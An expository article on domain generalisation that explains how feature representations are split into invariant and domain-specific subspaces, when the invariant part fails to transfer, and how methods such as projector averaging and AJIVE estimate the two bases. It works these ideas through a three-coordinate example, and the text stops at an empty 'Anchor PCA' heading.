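# Splitting learned representations into domain-invariant and domain-specific subspaces, and when the invariant part stops being invariant

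## What are the invariant and domain-specific parts of a representation?

A machine-learning model that classifies photographs, paragraphs or motion readings first turns each input into a list of numbers, called the feature vector, and computes its answer from that list. Some directions in the space of feature vectors behave the same way wherever the data come from, while others change with the hospital, the camera or the year. Splitting a representation means finding one set of directions for the stable part and another for the part that changes, so that a classifier can use only the stable part. This is meant to address distribution shift, which is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model is later used on. Much of the difficulty is in defining "stable".

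### Domains and distribution shift

A phone's accelerometer and gyroscope record how it moves. A model can often tell from a few seconds of these readings whether the owner is sitting, walking or climbing stairs, but it may not be able to on a different phone. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heterogeneity Activity Recognition* dataset (2015) contains readings from eight smartphones and four smartwatches, which nine people carried while they cycled, sat, stood, walked and took the stairs. *Smart Devices are Different* (2015), a study of 36 devices from 13 models, found that differences in the sensors and in how devices handle their readings significantly impair recognition.

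Each such setting is a domain, meaning a source of data with its own joint distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y. Many authors call it an "environment". What counts as one domain depends on the problem. *HAROOD* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2025), a benchmark for activity recognition, has separate tests for changes of person, body position, dataset and time. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, 2026) counts a new user, device or sensor position as a new domain, but not a conversion of units, because the process behind the data stays the same.

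*A benchmark for domain adaptation and generalization in smartphone-based human activity recognition* (Napoli, Duarte and colleagues, 2024) converted six smartphone datasets to common units, sampling rates and activity labels. A convolutional network trained and tested on different people within one dataset averaged 83.1% accuracy. The same kind of network averaged 72.2% when trained on five datasets and tested on the sixth. Accuracy was lower on the unseen dataset even though the network had trained on more datasets and the format differences had been removed.

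Moving a phone to another part of the body can cause a larger domain shift than switching to another dataset. Napoli and Borin measured how well a simple classifier separates two domains, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Changing the phone's position while keeping the same people, devices and protocol gave an average of 0.912. Switching to another dataset with the phone in roughly the same position gave 0.781.

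Source domains supply the training data, and the target domain is where the model must work. In domain adaptation, the learner has labelled source data and some target data, usually without labels. In domain generalisation, it has no target data. Both tasks need an assumption that links source to target. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that for any algorithm and any source data, there is some target on which the result will be poor. Two classical assumptions concern the whole input. Covariate shift fixes the distribution of the label given the input, P(Y | X), and lets the distribution of inputs vary. Label shift fixes P(X | Y) and lets the label frequencies vary. Assuming that only part of the representation stays fixed is weaker, and more believable for phones in pockets and on shins.

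### Bases, projectors and the split

Let f be a feature vector with d numbers. A direction is a vector b of length 1, and the inner product b^T f is how far f extends along b. For example, if d = 2, f = (3, 1) and b = (0.8, 0.6), then b^T f = 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.

An orthonormal basis is a set of such unit vectors at right angles. Written as the r columns of a matrix B, they satisfy B^T B = I, and their weighted sums form a subspace of dimension r. The projector onto that subspace is P = BB^T. Multiplying f by B^T gives its r coordinates inside the subspace, and multiplying those by B converts them back to a vector of length d. In the small case the coordinate is 3, so Pf = 3 × (0.8, 0.6) = (2.4, 1.8), the point of the subspace nearest to f. The complement I − P gives the remainder, (0.6, −0.8). The two pieces are at right angles, and their squared lengths, 9 and 1, add up to the squared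 length of f, which is 10.

A subspace has many orthonormal bases but only one orthogonal projector, P. Rotating the columns of B within the subspace changes the coordinates but not P, so a single column of an invariant basis need not mean anything by itself.

Now suppose that the whole space divides into an invariant subspace of dimension m and a domain-specific subspace of dimension d − m, at right angles to each other. With orthonormal bases B_inv and B_spe for the two, every feature vector has exactly one decomposition

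f = B_inv w_inv + B_spe w_spe.

*From Entanglement to Alignment* (Cai, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses this equation as the basis for DARSD, a domain-adaptation method for time series such as motion readings and machine vibrations. Multiplying both sides by B_inv^T leaves only the invariant coordinates, w_inv, because B_inv^T B_inv = I and B_inv^T B_spe = 0. If P = B_inv B_inv^T, the invariant part is Pf and the domain-specific part is (I − P)f.

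In practice the basis is estimated, so we need to measure how far its subspace is from the true one. For two single directions, we can use the angle between them. Larger subspaces with orthonormal bases B_1 and B_2 have several principal angles, whose cosines are the singular values of B_1^T B_2. For example, suppose one plane in three dimensions has basis (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and another has basis (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6). Then B_1^T B_2 is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.8, so the principal angles are 0°, because the planes share a direction, and about 37°. The squared cosines sum to 1.64, which is also the trace of the product of the two projectors. For identical planes the sum would be 2.

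### A three-coordinate example

A feature vector with three coordinates is enough to show most of the ways this split can succeed or fail. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the noise terms are independent Gaussians.

| | Domain A | Domain B | New domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinate 1 | y + unit noise | y + unit noise | y + unit noise |
| Coordinate 2 | 2y + unit noise | y + unit noise | −2y + unit noise |
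| Coordinate 3 | noise, standard deviation 3 | noise, standard deviation 1 | noise |

A and B are the source domains. Coordinate 1 has the same relation to the label everywhere. Coordinate 2 is a spurious feature: it predicts the label well in A, less well in B, and points the wrong way in the new domain. Coordinate 3 holds no information about the label, though in A it varies more than anything else. The set-up is a close relative of a standard model that Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, analyse, in which invariant features have a mean of y times a fixed vector, spurious features have a mean of y times a vector that varies with the domain, and the learner sees only a linear mixture of the two. (Without that mixing there would be nothing to find. Real networks do not line up their coordinates so conveniently.)

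The invariant basis is the single column (1, 0, 0), and the domain-specific basis consists of (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A reading of (1.4, 2.3, −4.0) splits into (1.4, 0, 0) and (0, 2.3, −4.0). The two subspaces are orthogonal, but this does not make their coordinates statistically independent. Coordinates 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.63 in A and 0.5 in B because both depend on y.

Suppose next that an algorithm returns (0.8, 0.6, 0) as its invariant basis, which is about 37° from the true invariant direction. The projected coordinate is 0.8 times coordinate 1 plus 0.6 times coordinate 2. Its average is 2.0y in A, 1.4y in B and −0.4y in the new domain. The domain-specific content that remains after projection is called leakage, and here it is large enough to reverse the sign in the new domain.

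### Four properties under one name

So far "invariant" has meant that coordinate 1 relates to the label in the same way in every domain. But Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, list several definitions in use and observe that they often contradict one another. The first three definitions below come from work on prediction, and the fourth comes from work on dimension reduction.

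- Marginal invariance: the features have the same distribution in every domain, whatever the labels.
- Label-conditional invariance: among inputs with the same label, the features have the same distribution in every domain. Wu and colleagues call features of this sort conditionally invariant components.
- Predictor invariance: the same predictor on top of the features is the best one in every domain.
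- Principal-subspace invariance: the direction lies in the leading principal subspace of every domain, that is, in the span of the k directions along which that domain's features vary most.

Predictor invariance depends on how predictions are scored, because the score determines which predictor is "best". *Against All Likelihood* (2026) considers cross-entropy, a loss that scores predicted probabilities, with no restriction on the form of the classifier. Predictor invariance is then equivalent to conditional independence of the label and the domain given the features, meaning that once the features are known, the domain adds no information about the label. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) starts from the same requirement. It calls a set of input variables invariant if the distribution of the label given those variables is the same in all environments, and measures departures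 from invariance by the spread of these distributions around their average.

The three coordinates fare as follows in the source domains A and B, with k = 2 for the principal subspaces.

| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal | holds | fails: variance 5 in A, 2 in B | fails: variance 9 in A, 1 in B |
| Label-conditional | holds | fails: mean 2y in A, y in B | fails: variance 9 in A, 1 in B |
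| Predictor | holds: log-odds of y = +1 are twice the coordinate | fails: log-odds are 4 times the coordinate in A, twice in B | holds, but emptily: the odds are always even |
| Principal-subspace | fails: 63° away from A's leading plane | fails: 27° away from A's leading plane | leads in A, ties for second place in B |

The one coordinate worth keeping lies mostly outside the plane in the last row. The plane's first direction, the one that varies most in A, is pure noise, and its second is a blend of coordinates 1 and 2 in the ratio 1 to 2. Principal directions are ordered by variance, which need not be related to the label.

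Coordinate 2 also shows that whether a coordinate counts as invariant can depend on how predictions are scored. If only the predicted label counts, and not the probability, the best rule in both A and B is to use the coordinate's sign. Coordinate 2 then passes the invariance test on both source domains and fails only on the new domain.

Marginal invariance fails as a criterion more seriously when we compare A with the new domain. Coordinate 2 is 2y plus noise in A and −2y plus noise in the new domain. Since y is +1 half the time, both distributions have the same two humps, at +2 and −2, and no test that ignores the labels could tell them apart. But coordinate 2's correlation with the label is +0.89 in A and −0.89 in the new domain. Wu and colleagues call this a label-flipping feature. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) makes the general point that an invariant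 representation and a small source error together do not guarantee a small target error.

When label frequencies differ between domains, even coordinate 1 is invariant under some definitions but not others. Suppose y is +1 in 50% of cases in one domain and 90% in another. The distribution of coordinate 1 given the label is the same in both domains, so label-conditional invariance holds. The coordinate's overall mean moves from 0 to 0.8, so marginal invariance fails. Predictor invariance also fails, because the best cut-off between the two labels moves from 0 to about −1.1 when +1 becomes more common. Wang and Veitch restore predictor invariance by reweighting each domain to the same label frequencies.

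Forcing features to have the same distribution in both domains (marginal invariance) does harm when the label distributions differ. Suppose 50% of examples are labeled +1 in one domain and 90% in the other. Any classifier on top of the invariant features must predict +1 equally often in both domains, so its error rates in the two domains must add up to at least 40 percentage points. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) states the general result that when label distributions differ, better alignment of the feature distributions means a worse joint error.

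*Anchor PCA* (Seiter, Fries and colleagues, 2026) defines the maximal invariant subspace as the intersection of all the domains' top-k principal subspaces. Unlike the other definitions of invariance, this one neither refers to labels nor requires equal distributions. The paper gives an example with four dimensions, three domains and k = 3. One direction has variances of 140, 120 and 80 in the three domains, and another has 90, 70 and 120. Both count as invariant because they are among the top three in every domain, even though their distributions change. The direction with the largest variance, 320, does not count because it is among the top three in only one domain.

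A convenient way to find the intersection is to average the projectors onto each domain's leading subspace. A direction has eigenvalue 1 under this average projector exactly when every domain's subspace contains it. In the illustration, the four eigenvalues sum to 3. The two shared directions each have eigenvalue 1, so the eigenvalues of the other two directions sum to 1. Raising k makes more directions count as invariant.

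Wang and Veitch argue that the choice among the three definitions that concern prediction depends on the causal structure of the problem. They assume that the association between nuisance factors and the label varies across domains, while causal relations stay fixed. One of their cases is a model that screens retinal photographs for disease in 11 Thai clinics, where lighting, camera wear and the use of eye drops varied. The disease affects the photograph, not the reverse, and in problems with this structure the part of the input that nuisance factors do not affect has label-conditional invariance. Other causal structures call for marginal or predictor invariance, and enforcing the wrong one can increase dependence on the nuisance factors. Activity recognition resembles the retinal case because walking produces the accelerometer signal, and so does the three-coordinate example, because y produces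 the features. In that example, label-conditional invariance is therefore the appropriate property. Only coordinate 1 has it, so the true dimension m is 1. Under predictor invariance, m would be 2, because adding coordinate 3 to coordinate 1 changes no prediction.

Whichever property we choose, it holds relative to a set of domains. Coordinate 2 is marginally invariant across A and the new domain, but not once B is added. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) argues that, in general, each added domain imposes another constraint, so the invariant subspace can only shrink and may lose predictive information that some of the domains share.

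## Why should the invariant part carry over to a new domain?

An invariance that holds across the source domains helps on a new domain only if it also holds there, and we cannot tell whether it does from source data alone. Two arguments describe the further conditions needed. The first bounds the target error by comparing the source and target domains, and is the usual reason for matching their feature distributions. The second assumes that some features keep a fixed relation to the label, which is a reason to use only those features.

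### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained on one domain should work on another. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the email of current users and then has to serve a new user. Choose a class of classifiers H, such as all linear ones. They prove that, for every classifier h in H,

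target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d + λ,

plus a sampling term that shrinks as the unlabelled samples from the two domains grow.

The source error is the share of current users' emails that the filter gets wrong. The distance d compares the inputs in the two domains and ignores the labels. Two classifiers in H may disagree more often on inputs from one domain than on inputs from the other. The largest difference between their two disagreement rates, over all pairs in H, is ½ d. One can estimate a distance of this kind by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The distance is near 0 if the classifier does no better than chance, and near its maximum of 2 if it separates them perfectly.

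The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H can reach. If users broadly agree about what counts as spam, one filter can work for everyone and λ is small. If some users want newsletters that others consider junk, λ is large. Ben-David and colleagues point out that we cannot then expect to find a good target classifier by training on the source. Measuring λ requires target labels, which the learner usually lacks.

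The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the classifier that attains λ.

1. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on target inputs.
2. That disagreement rate is at most ½ d higher on target inputs than on source inputs.
3. On source inputs, h and h* disagree at most as often as their two source errors added together.

Adding these up gives the source error of h, ½ d, and the two errors of h*, which sum to λ.

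The bound suggests finding features that make the domains look alike while keeping the source error low. This approach leaves out λ because nobody can measure it, but changing the features also changes λ. To see how much this matters in the three-coordinate example, let A be the source and the new domain the target, and let the classifier predict the label from the sign of a single coordinate.

| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
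| --- | --- | --- |
| Source error | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| ½ d | 0 | 0 |
| λ | 31.7% | 100% |
| Bound on target error | 47.6% | 102.3% |
| Actual target error | 15.9% | 97.7% |

Coordinate 2 looks better on the two measurable terms, but its λ is 100%. At every reading, the odds of y = +1 in the new domain are the reverse of the odds in A, so any classifier's errors in the two domains add up to 100%. The bound is loose even for coordinate 1, where it is three times the actual error, so it is more useful for listing what has to go right than for predicting the error.

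### Features with a fixed relation to the label

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, consider predicting a number Y from many inputs. They assume that for some subset of the inputs, X_S, the distribution of Y given X_S is the same in every domain. They also assume the relation is linear, so that Y = α^T X_S + ε, where the noise ε is independent of X_S and has the same distribution in every domain. The predictor α^T X_S differs from Y by ε, so its mean squared error is the variance of ε in every domain. This error stays the same however the other inputs change, because the predictor does not use them.

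They also prove that no other linear predictor has a lower worst-case error over all the targets that preserve this relation. In one such target, the remaining inputs are noise unrelated to the label. Using them cannot reduce the error there, so every other linear predictor has at least as high an error on that target as the invariant predictor has on any target.

For classifiers, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) states a similar result: if features allow one classifier to be optimal in all environments, low error in the training environments is enough for low error in all of them. Invariant risk minimisation tries to find such features by training. The argument is simpler with label-conditional invariance, which suits our example. Any fixed rule based on coordinate 1 has the same error rate in every domain among cases with y = +1, and likewise among cases with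 y = −1. Its overall error can therefore change only if the mix of labels changes. The sign rule's overall error stays the same even then, because its error rate is the same for both labels.

This argument needs the invariance to persist in the target domain. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues note that a learner can test for invariance across the source domains but cannot test whether it extends to the target. The other argument has a similar limitation because it needs a small λ, which source data cannot confirm either.

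Several sets of features may also pass the test. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) proposes choosing the set whose predictor has the lowest estimated worst-case risk.

### Accuracy in the three-coordinate example

Coordinate 1 is y plus standard normal noise, so its sign matches that of y unless the noise is large enough to flip it. A standard normal variable is below 1 with probability 84.1%, so the sign rule is 84.1% accurate in all three domains.

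We now fit a linear discriminant, a standard linear classifier, to equal amounts of data from A and B. When the coordinates are uncorrelated within each class, as they are here, each coordinate's weight is proportional to the gap between its class means divided by its variance within a class. Coordinate 1 has mean y and variance 1, so its weight is 1. Coordinate 2 has mean 1.5y in the pooled data. Its variance within a class is 1.25, of which 1 comes from the noise and 0.25 from the difference between the two domains' means. Its weight is therefore 1.5/1.25 = 1.2. Coordinate 3 has the same mean for both labels, so its weight is 0.

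The discriminant's score is coordinate 1 plus 1.2 times coordinate 2. Its noise has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1.44), or about 1.56.

| | Average score | Accuracy of the discriminant | Accuracy of coordinate 1 alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain A | 3.4y | 98.5% | 84.1% |
| Domain B | 2.2y | 92.0% | 84.1% |
| New domain | −1.4y | 18.5% | 84.1% |

Choosing between the two classifiers by source accuracy would favor the discriminant, which averages 95.3% on A and B. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much the mean of coordinate 2 can change across domains. This mean is cy, where c is 2 in A, 1 in B and −2 in the new domain. The discriminant is more accurate than coordinate 1 when c is above 0.47, and less accurate than guessing when c is below −0.83.

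Suppose c varies across future domains as a normal variable with mean 1.5, the midpoint of its values in A and B. The discriminant then has the higher average accuracy unless the standard deviation of c exceeds about 1.9. The values 2 and 1 suggest a much smaller spread. So the data from A and B show that coordinate 2 is unstable, but they provide no evidence that it is unstable enough to drop.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove something similar for regression. In their model, an extra input equals γY plus noise, and γ varies at random from domain to domain. If γ has mean zero, the invariant predictor has a lower average error on unseen domains than a predictor fitted to the pooled data. If the mean is not zero, the same is true once γ varies enough. The case for invariance is therefore strongest when domains differ a lot, or when worst-case error matters more than average error.

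### When matching the feature distributions backfires

A learner can follow the recipe from Ben-David and colleagues' bound perfectly and still fail. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample whose input is a single number x. In the source domain, x is uniform between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 when x is above −½. In the target domain, x is uniform between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 when x is below 1½. The single rule "predict 1 when x is between −½ and 1½" is always right in both domains, so λ is 0.

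Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes both distributions uniform between 0 and 1, so the distance between them becomes zero. But the source label is now 1 for inputs above ½, while the target label is 1 for inputs below ½. At each point, every classifier is wrong in exactly one of the two domains, so its two error rates add up to 100%, and any reduction in source error raises target error by the same amount. Matching the distributions has raised λ from 0 to 1.

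The failure here comes from pairing the wrong halves of the two domains, not from label frequencies, since labels 0 and 1 are equally common in both. Replacing each target input x by 2 − x instead of x − 1 also makes the features uniform between 0 and 1, but now the labels agree and one classifier classifies every input in both domains correctly. Without target labels, a learner cannot tell these two transformations apart.

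Matching features also does harm when label frequencies differ, as we have seen. For that case the same paper proves a lower bound:

source error + target error ≥ ½ (D_label − D_feature)².

D_label is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the label frequencies in the two domains, and D_feature is the same distance between their feature distributions. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The bound applies when D_label is at least as large as D_feature, even if each domain has its own transformation.

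The formula's lower bound on the total error is far from tight. If 50% of labels are +1 in one domain and 90% in the other, D_label is 0.38, and the bound for perfectly matched features is about 7 percentage points, compared with 40 from the direct argument in the previous section. In the counterexample the formula gives 0, though the errors add up to 100%.

The paper also reports experiments on three sets of digit images, MNIST, USPS and SVHN, whose label frequencies differ. The experiments used a domain-adversarial network, which trains its features so that a second network cannot classify them by domain. In all four transfers that the paper plots, target accuracy rose quickly, in fewer than ten iterations, and then slowly fell while source accuracy kept rising. This pattern fits the lower bound, but the datasets differ in much more than label frequencies, and mismatched classes like those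 in the counterexample could also produce it.

The usual reply is to match the feature distributions separately for each label, as *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* proposes. The overall feature distributions can then differ as much as the label frequencies require, and the lower bound no longer forces a high total error. For coordinate 1, for example, the sign rule still has an error of 15.9% in each domain when 50% of labels are positive in one and 90% in the other. The two errors total 31.7 percentage points, which is below the 40-point lower bound for features with matched overall distributions.

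This reply also handles the counterexample, because matching label by label rules out the bad transformation, but it requires labels in both domains. Several labelled sources meet that requirement, and comparing A with B label by label reveals the problem with coordinate 2. If the target is unlabelled, the learner has to guess its labels or make some further assumption about the shift, and the method can fail if the guess or assumption is wrong.

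### What the discarded part was worth

A second objection is that the invariant part, even if it is stable, may not be enough for accurate prediction. Projecting onto a smaller subspace discards information that the classifier cannot recover. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) argues that requiring domain invariance is too strict when the domains partly overlap, and gives examples in which training on the source alone does better. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, note that plain source training frequently beats invariance methods on realistic benchmarks. They explain that the source domains are usually not enough to identify the invariant features, and that even the right invariant features may predict a particular target poorly.

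*Invariant Subspace Decomposition* (Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister, 2025) reports a physical experiment that shows how little can be left in the invariant part. In a tunnel with a light sensor at one end, a strong lamp shines through two polarising filters, whose relative angle changes over time and alters how much light gets through. Light from two weak LEDs reaches the sensor without passing through the filters. The task is to predict the sensor reading from the settings of the three lights without knowing the angle. The first 7,000 readings served as history and the last 1,000 as the test. The table gives the share of variance that each predictor explained, with a negative value meaning that it did worse than a constant guess.

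| | History | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invariant part only | 0.019 | 0.062 |
| Ordinary least squares | 0.558 | −10.703 |

This result gives some support to both sides of the debate. Ordinary regression relied on the strong lamp and failed badly when the angle changed. The invariant part avoided that failure but explained only about 6% of the variance.

Zhong, Pan and Lei (2024), in *Bridging Domains with Approximately Shared Features*, argue that sorting features into invariant and spurious is too crude. In their model, each feature has a weight for predicting the label, drawn separately for each domain. The weights of "content" features vary around a common average, almost not at all for strictly invariant features and somewhat more for approximately shared ones. The weights of "environmental" features vary widely around zero. The learner identifies the content features from the source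 domains, then fine-tunes on labelled target data with a penalty on predictions that rely on other features. Zhong and colleagues prove that the excess target error then goes to zero as the target sample grows, whereas in the earlier analyses they compare with, some error from the source domains always remained.

The guarantee assumes that the target's weights come from the same distribution as the sources' weights. Coordinate 2 shows why this assumption matters. It predicts in the right direction in both A and B, so it would look like an approximately shared feature, and only labelled data from the new domain would correct the mistake of treating it as one.

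Their experiments give modest support for keeping approximately shared features when there are no target labels. They trained a network that separates invariant, approximately shared and domain-specific features, and tested it on unseen domains in four image benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy.

| | Plain training | Invariant features | Invariant and approximately shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
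| OfficeHome | 70.4% | 71.6% | 72.3% |
| PACS | 85.2% | 81.6% | 81.0% |
| TerraIncognita | 47.9% | 52.4% | 52.3% |
| VLCS | 78.6% | 77.3% | 78.0% |

Adding the approximately shared features raised accuracy on two benchmarks and lowered it on the other two, each time by less than one percentage point. Plain training beat both versions on PACS and VLCS. Zhong and colleagues conclude that approximately shared features do not always help. They found that a more invariant set of features may do well with little or no target data, while a more diverse set does better when there is plenty of target data for fine-tuning.

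Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang (2026), in *Learning When the Concept Shifts*, work out exactly when it helps to discard everything outside the invariant subspace. In their linear model, an unobserved factor affects both the inputs and the outcome, and its distribution changes between source and target. This shift changes the best weights on directions outside the invariant subspace, but not the best predictor within it.

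Suppose the best weight on a single direction changes from a_S in the source to a_T in the target. In the target, keeping the old weight adds an error proportional to (a_S − a_T)², and dropping the direction adds an error proportional to a_T². Dropping it is therefore better only if the weight has changed sign or shrunk to less than half its old value. A direction whose weight falls by a third is still worth keeping, even though it is unstable.

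The method looks for a subspace that predicts well on the source, with an adjustable penalty for directions along which the inputs vary differently in the two domains. Adjusting the penalty allows compromises between keeping everything and keeping only what is stable. In a study of European regions, with rural areas as the source and urban areas as the target, target predictions kept improving as the penalty grew. In data on forest fires and on wine quality, target error first fell and then rose, so an intermediate penalty worked best. These datasets are small tables with at most eleven inputs and one source domain each. The results show that the trade-off exists, but not which penalty would work best for a large network.

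### Re-estimating the part that changes

Coordinate 2 is harmful in the new domain only if the classifier still uses it as it did before. A classifier adjusted for the reversal would use coordinate 1 minus 2 times coordinate 2 as its score and be right 98.7% of the time, against 84.1% for coordinate 1 alone. Five labelled readings would be enough to reveal the reversal, because their average of y times coordinate 2 would be about −2, with a standard error of 0.45.

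Lazzaretto and colleagues build a method on this idea for data that arrive over time. They split the input space into two orthogonal subspaces, chosen so that the inputs' projections onto them are uncorrelated at all times. The regression weights stay constant in the invariant subspace but may change in the residual one. The method estimates the constant weights from the whole history and the changing weights from only a recent window. When there are no recent labels, it uses only the invariant part. They prove that this is the best choice in the worst case if all changes stay within the residual subspace.

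The gain comes from having fewer weights to estimate from scarce recent data. With n historical observations and m recent ones, the prediction error is of the order of

(dimension of the invariant subspace)/n + (dimension of the residual subspace)/m,

multiplied by the noise variance. A fresh regression on the recent window alone has an error of the order of (number of inputs)/m. One of their simulations has ten inputs, an invariant subspace of dimension 7 and 6,000 historical observations. With a window of 15, the two expressions come to about 0.20 and 0.67. In the simulation the method did have lower errors than a fresh regression when the window was short, and the two were about equal when it reached 100 observations.

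This calculation assumes the two subspaces are known. Lazzaretto and colleagues say that estimating them is the method's main limitation, because the estimation is sensitive to noise and needs a long history. With too little history, the estimated invariant subspace is likely to include some directions that change. In the light tunnel, the method did only slightly better than a regression fitted from scratch to the last eight readings, as expected from the formula when only one of the three dimensions is invariant.

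Target labels can also help decide which features to trust. Kostin and colleagues study linear regression with plenty of source data, a few labelled target examples, and several candidate sets of features that may be invariant. Each set gives one predictor trained on the source. If the best predictor's target error is lower than the others' by a margin Δ, benefiting from it takes on the order of 1/Δ target labels, and they prove that no algorithm can reliably use fewer. Ordinary cross-validation may need on the order of 1/Δ². Ignoring constants, that is roughly 10,000 labels instead of 100 for a margin of 0.01. Large shifts tend to produce large margins, so knowing which features are invariant helps most when the target is very different from the source. When the predictors perform almost equally well on the target, a small sample is not enough to identify the best one, but choosing another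 adds little error.

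## How are the two bases computed from data in several domains?

The error formulas above assume the invariant subspace is known. In practice, we must compute it from each source domain's feature vectors. The simplest methods need neither labels nor training. They apply standard matrix decompositions to each domain's features and look for directions that lie in the leading principal subspace of every domain.

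### Why pooling the domains fails

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the k orthogonal directions along which data vary most. These are the k eigenvectors of the covariance matrix that have the largest eigenvalues, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. Running PCA on the average of several domains' covariance matrices gives one basis for all of them, but a direction can have a high average variance just because the data in one domain vary a great deal along it.

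This happens in the four-dimensional example by Seiter and colleagues, which has two invariant directions, a and b. In the plane perpendicular to both, each of the three domains has one high-variance direction, which rotates by 50° from one domain to the next. The variances along these directions are 220, 90 and 320. Pooled PCA with k = 3 keeps a and this whole plane but drops b. The table compares b with the direction that replaces it.

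| Variance along | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b | 90 | 70 | 120 | 93.3 |
| The direction that displaces b | 217 | 53 | 11 | 93.6 |

The displacing direction matters a lot in domain 1 and hardly at all in domain 3, but its average is slightly higher.

Pooling can fail even when no domain has an outsized variance and the data contain no noise. Yang and Ma (2025), in *Estimating shared subspace with AJIVE*, give an example with two small data matrices whose rows are features and whose columns are samples:

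A_1 = (1, 0, 0)^T (1, 0, 0) + ε (0, 1, −1)^T (1, 1, 1)

A_2 = (1, 0, 0)^T (1, 0, 0) + ε (0, 1, 1)^T (1, 1, 1)

In each product, the column vector is a direction among the features, and the row vector says how much of it each sample has. The two matrices share the direction (1, 0, 0), and each has one further direction of its own. Now place the matrices side by side and compute the leading left singular vectors of the result. This "stacking" is equivalent to finding the leading eigenvectors of the average of A_1 A_1^T and A_2 A_2^T, which is

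| | | |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ε | 0 |
| ε | 3ε² | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 3ε² |

The off-diagonal ε prevents the shared direction from being an eigenvector of this matrix. The leading eigenvector is about 6° from the shared direction when ε = 0.1 and about 38° from it when ε = 0.5. The off-diagonal entry arises because the first sample contains both the shared direction and the matrix's own direction, so the amounts of the two are correlated across samples. More data with the same correlation would not reduce the error.

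### Averaging projectors instead of covariances

Both problems go away if we use the average projector, which compares the domains' subspaces and ignores how much variance each direction has within them. The steps are:

1. For each domain e, compute the covariance matrix and its k leading eigenvectors, and write them as the columns of B_e.
2. Form the projector P_e = B_e B_e^T.
3. Average the projectors over all domains.
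4. Use the eigenvectors of the average with eigenvalues near 1 as the invariant basis, and the remaining eigenvectors as the domain-specific basis.

Each eigenvalue is the average squared cosine of the angles between its eigenvector and the domains' subspaces. In Yang and Ma's example, the average projector is a diagonal matrix with entries 1, ½ and ½, so the shared direction is clearly the one with eigenvalue 1. In the four-dimensional example, a and b have eigenvalue 1, and the other two eigenvalues are 0.61 and 0.39. The variance of 320 in domain 3 no longer outweighs b's variance of 70 in domain 2.

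A domain's top k directions are still the ones with the most variance in that domain. A direction that ranks just below the cut-off in one domain is not counted there, even if it has high variance in the others, so the result depends on k.

With real data, estimation error pushes all the eigenvalues below 1, so we need a tolerance. It has to be tighter when there are more domains, because a direction that only nine out of ten domains share can produce an eigenvalue of 0.9. By default, Seiter and colleagues accept eigenvalues within 0.05 of the largest one, and reduce this tolerance once the smallest domain has more than about 300 samples.

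### AJIVE

*Angle-based joint and individual variation explained* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) introduces AJIVE, a method built on the same calculation. AJIVE compares several kinds of measurement on the same subjects, such as gene activity and mutations in the same tumours. The columns of each data matrix are subjects, so the data sets share patterns across subjects, which lie in the row space of each matrix.

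Our problem is the other way round, because the domains have the same features but different samples. To carry AJIVE over, we let rows be features and columns be samples, as Yang and Ma do, and look for a shared column space. The algorithm then has three steps:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of each domain's matrix, and keep enough leading left singular vectors to cover both its shared directions and its own.
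2. Place these bases side by side and decompose the result. Its leading left singular vectors form the shared basis.
3. Project each domain's data onto the shared basis to get the joint part. Decompose the remainder to get a basis for that domain's individual part.

Squaring the singular values from step 2 and dividing by the number of domains gives the eigenvalues of the average projector. AJIVE therefore finds the invariant basis in the way described above, and Yang and Ma prove that, without noise, it recovers the shared subspace exactly. The third step gives each domain its own small basis, instead of one large complement for everything that is not shared, and excludes directions that hold only noise from both parts.

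Feng and colleagues tested AJIVE on two simulated data sets, one with 100 features and the other with 10,000. The values in the first were almost four orders of magnitude larger. AJIVE recovered the shared pattern even though the patterns specific to each data set were only 45° apart, close enough to be mistaken for a shared one. Joining the two matrices and decomposing the result failed completely. However, about 80% of the shared pattern in the 10,000-feature data set lay in its third principal component, so AJIVE missed the pattern if it kept only the first two components.

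AJIVE also removes a shared direction if any of the data sets contains too little of it. In a study of 616 breast tumours with four kinds of measurement, this check removed one of two candidate directions because the mutation data barely contained it. Feng and colleagues then ran AJIVE again on what was left of the other three data sets, and found a direction that separates basal-like tumours from the rest with an area under the ROC curve of 0.996, where 1 means perfect separation. All the gene-expression features together scored 0.999. Requiring every domain to share a direction can therefore discard very good predictors.

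### Anchor PCA

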